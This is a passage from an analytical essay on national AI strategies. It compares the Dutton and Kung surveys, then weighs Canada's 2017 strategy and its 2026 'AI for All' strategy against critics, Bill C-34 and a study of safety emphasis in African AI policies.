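A lack of money doesn't explain why some strategies were so narrow. South Korea had the largest budget in the table, but Kung's profile lists measures in only three areas, which are research, talent and industrialization. Taiwan had measures in four areas, and India covered all eight with no funding. Covering more areas doesn't necessarily make a strategy more serious, because mentioning a topic costs much less than paying for a program.

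A government's other policies may also cover areas that its AI strategy neglects. South Korea's AI strategy had nothing on retraining workers, but the country may still have had a retraining policy.

The newer strategies were still weak on inclusion. Estonia, Malta and Qatar had no measures for it. Norway's only measure was a planned white paper on the language, culture and society of the Sami, an Indigenous people, with a focus on digitalization.

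### Topics without a category

The eight policy areas in Dutton's survey don't include the safety of advanced AI, military use, computing power or international coordination. Dutton doesn't claim that governments neglected these topics, and the heat map can't show whether they did.

Some governments did have measures on them, which ended up scattered among the eight areas in Kung's profiles.

| Topic | Measure | Policy area in Kung's profiles |
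|---|---|---|
| Safety of advanced AI | Singapore: research on AI safety and alignment | Scientific research |
| Safety of advanced AI | Lithuania: more investment in AI safety and security | Ethical AI standards |
| Military use | South Korea: large defense projects | Industrialization |
| Military use | Sweden: defense research | Scientific research |
| Computing power | South Korea: a supercomputer and AI chips | Industrialization |
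| Computing power | Serbia: a shared national computing platform | Data and digital infrastructure |
| International coordination | European Union: work toward a global consensus on AI ethics | Ethical AI standards |
| International coordination | Qatar: diplomacy on sharing data between countries | Data and digital infrastructure |

The heat map doesn't distinguish a government that is building AI chips and weapons from one that gives grants to start-ups, because both score under industrialization. It also has no column for safety. That column would probably have been nearly blank in 2018, which may be why it was left out, but including it would have shown how little the strategies covered safety.

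### Whether governments followed through

Neither edition measured what governments did with their strategies, and Kung leaves that question open. Kung also asks whether the strategies affected recruitment, research output or the economy, and whether including or leaving out a policy area changes the results. If it doesn't, the gaps in the heat map matter much less.

Kung's lists allow one small test of whether governments kept their promises. Ten governments without a strategy were working on one at the time of the first edition, and Dutton wrote that ten governments intended to publish within a year. By January 2020, 14 months later, only Estonia and Malta had done so. Austria, Israel, Malaysia, Poland and Sri Lanka were still working on theirs, and Kung found no news from Kenya, New Zealand or Tunisia. Publishing a strategy is one of the easier promises to keep, so I'd be wary of assuming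 that governments did better on the measures in their strategies.

### Canada's narrow first strategy

Canada is a useful case because it has had time to see results and has since written a very different strategy. The stated goal of its 2017 strategy was to raise Canada's international profile in AI research and training. Kung's profile of that strategy lists no measures on the future of work, data, AI in government or inclusion.

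Attard-Frost (2022), then a PhD student researching AI governance, criticized this in *The Globe and Mail*. Attard-Frost's main complaint was that Canada had kept to research and development while other wealthy countries had moved on to workers, industry, data and inclusion. Attard-Frost based this on CIFAR's own reporting, using a survey that was not meant to evaluate strategies as evidence against the strategy CIFAR ran. Kung's profiles support the factual part of the criticism.

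Attard-Frost also thought Canada's AI policies were badly coordinated. The federal government had a directive on automated decisions, an advisory council and a C$1.8 billion program for innovation clusters, and several provinces had plans of their own. None of this was part of the CIFAR strategy. Attard-Frost wanted a council of federal departments and other governments to take over planning, and CIFAR to supply the council with information.

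This complicates Dutton's definition. In 2018 Dutton left the United States off the list for lacking coordination and put Canada first. Four years later, Attard-Frost praised the United States for its coordination and criticized Canada for having so little. Both could be right, since the United States had published a strategy in the meantime, but the contrast suggests that one well-run program can be mistaken for a coordinated national policy.

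Attard-Frost's argument about public opinion is weaker. Canada ranked 27th out of 28 countries in a poll on whether people thought AI would improve their lives. Attard-Frost attributes this to the government's failure to deliver broad prosperity, but people can distrust AI for many other reasons.

The 2017 strategy seems to have done well on its own terms. CIFAR had planned 50 research chairs in 2018, and by 2026 the program had 130, according to the Government of Canada. But only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms the figure was about 8%, compared with 18% in France and 26% in Germany. Nearly 70% of start-ups led by Canadians ended up with headquarters abroad. These numbers are roughly what one would expect from a country that paid for research and not much else, though they don't prove that the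 strategy was too narrow.

### "AI for All"

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's new strategy, "AI for All", on June 4 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The government aims for 60% of businesses to adopt AI by 2034. It also expects 250,000 new jobs within five years, up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people, and about C$200 billion in extra economic output.

The strategy is unclear about whether its target of 250,000 jobs is a maximum or a minimum. In one part the government says it will help create "up to" 250,000 jobs, and in another it projects "over" 250,000.

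The target of 60% adoption by 2034 is at least clear, and it's ambitious. The strategy cites a survey in which 14.5% of businesses planned to be using AI by mid-2026, up 2.5 percentage points in a year. To meet the target, adoption would have to rise by nearly six points a year. That could happen, since the use of a new technology often speeds up, but the government doesn't show how its programs would achieve that rate.

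Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, puts the strategy's spending at C$2.3 billion, about 18 times the 2017 sum. Recycled money is again a problem. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) describes a mix of new and already-announced measures. The strategy also refers to more than C$2 billion in existing computing investments and C$1.75 billion from the 2025 budget to encourage venture capital, which a reader could mistakenly add to the C$2.3 billion.

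Much of the new money is for things that had no category in 2018. The government plans a public supercomputer, C$700 million to give smaller companies affordable computing power, and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models and studies their risks. The institute's funding is about 2% of Riehl's total. Testing models costs far less than building data centers, so the small share doesn't by itself show that safety was an afterthought.

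### The argument over regulation and rights

The government argues that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and that they will use it only if they trust it. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems in a study that the strategy cites, so the government presents safety rules as a way to speed up adoption. Besides the new privacy and online safety laws, it promises a certification program for trustworthy AI products and work on labeling AI-generated content. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, also argued for adoption and for Canadian alternatives to foreign technology in an interview with Nichols (2026) in *Q&A*.

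Critics mostly accept that trust matters but dispute whether the strategy provides it. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, welcomes the spending on skills, computing and health data but calls the strategy "legally thin". It wants a law like the European Union's AI Act, with stricter duties for riskier uses, and a way for people to get compensation when AI harms them.

CIPPIC also checked the strategy against 31 of its own recommendations and found 16 of them in it. Most of the missing ones concern law. The strategy matches seven of CIPPIC's nine recommendations on innovation and the workforce, but only three of nine on how to legislate and none of three on intellectual property. The recommendations are one group's wish list, but the overall pattern is hard to dispute, even though some of the marking is harsh. For example, CIPPIC gives no credit for aligning with international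 standards, although the government plans to fund Canadian work on them.

Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) summarizes a magazine article by Cynthia Khoo, a senior fellow at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group. Khoo argues that the strategy neglects regulation and human rights and leaves people to protect themselves, and calls it "a few notches above a coercive vision board". Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reports that opposition Conservatives and independent experts found the strategy "very short on details".

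The government acted on one of its promises almost at once, introducing Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, reduce the risk of harmful content and have a plan for users in crisis. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step but said its value depends on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026).

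The bill weakens the claim that the strategy is only words, but it doesn't address CIPPIC's main objection. The government itself warns in the strategy that AI will make important decisions about hiring, lending and health care, and rules for chatbots won't help someone who is denied a loan by an algorithm. The promised privacy law might help, but the strategy has too little detail to tell.

In *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, Marijan argues that the Canadian government treats AI mainly as a domestic economic matter, while the United States and China treat it as a source of power. Marijan likes the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 to share research and infrastructure, but finds the plans for it undeveloped. Marijan also wants Canada to discuss military AI with rivals as well as friends.

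The criticism is a little overstated, since one of the strategy's six pillars is about alliances, and the government plans to favor AI with both civilian and military uses. But these plans are mostly about markets, supply and security for Canada and its partners, and contain little about limiting how armies use AI.

### Safety in newer strategies

Canada is a rich country with its own AI companies, so it may not be typical. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and public statements from 2023 to 2026, and rated how much weight each gave to development and to safety.

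All 13 national documents put a high emphasis on development. Iluobe and Selvan rated six of them low on safety, those of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia. They rated South Africa's medium and the other six medium-high or high, with Morocco's and Nigeria's at the top. These ratings are more evenly split than one would expect from their general conclusion that African governments pay comparatively little attention to safety.

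Iluobe and Selvan's conclusion is better supported for long-term risks. In their ratings, "safety" includes ethics and governance, so it overlaps with Dutton's ethics category. When governments discussed risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found very little on the concentration of power in a few companies or states, or on the risks of increasingly capable AI systems.

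One explanation is that poor countries have more urgent problems and will turn to safety later. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept this but point out that some of the harm has already happened. During Kenya's 2022 election, for instance, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. They also suspect that large technology companies influence which issues governments take up. Their explanation for the neglect of long-term risks seems more convincing to me. They argue that privacy and disinformation have visible victims and fit existing regulations, while no single government can do much about the concentration of power in AI.

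The ratings depend on the researchers' judgment, as Dutton's did, and they are not always consistent. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scores medium-high on safety, while its speeches score low. This may reflect a real difference between what officials write and what leaders say in public, which is a reason not to judge a government by its strategy alone.

Laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set binding duties for developers of the most advanced AI. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A survey of national strategies would miss these laws because they were passed by states.
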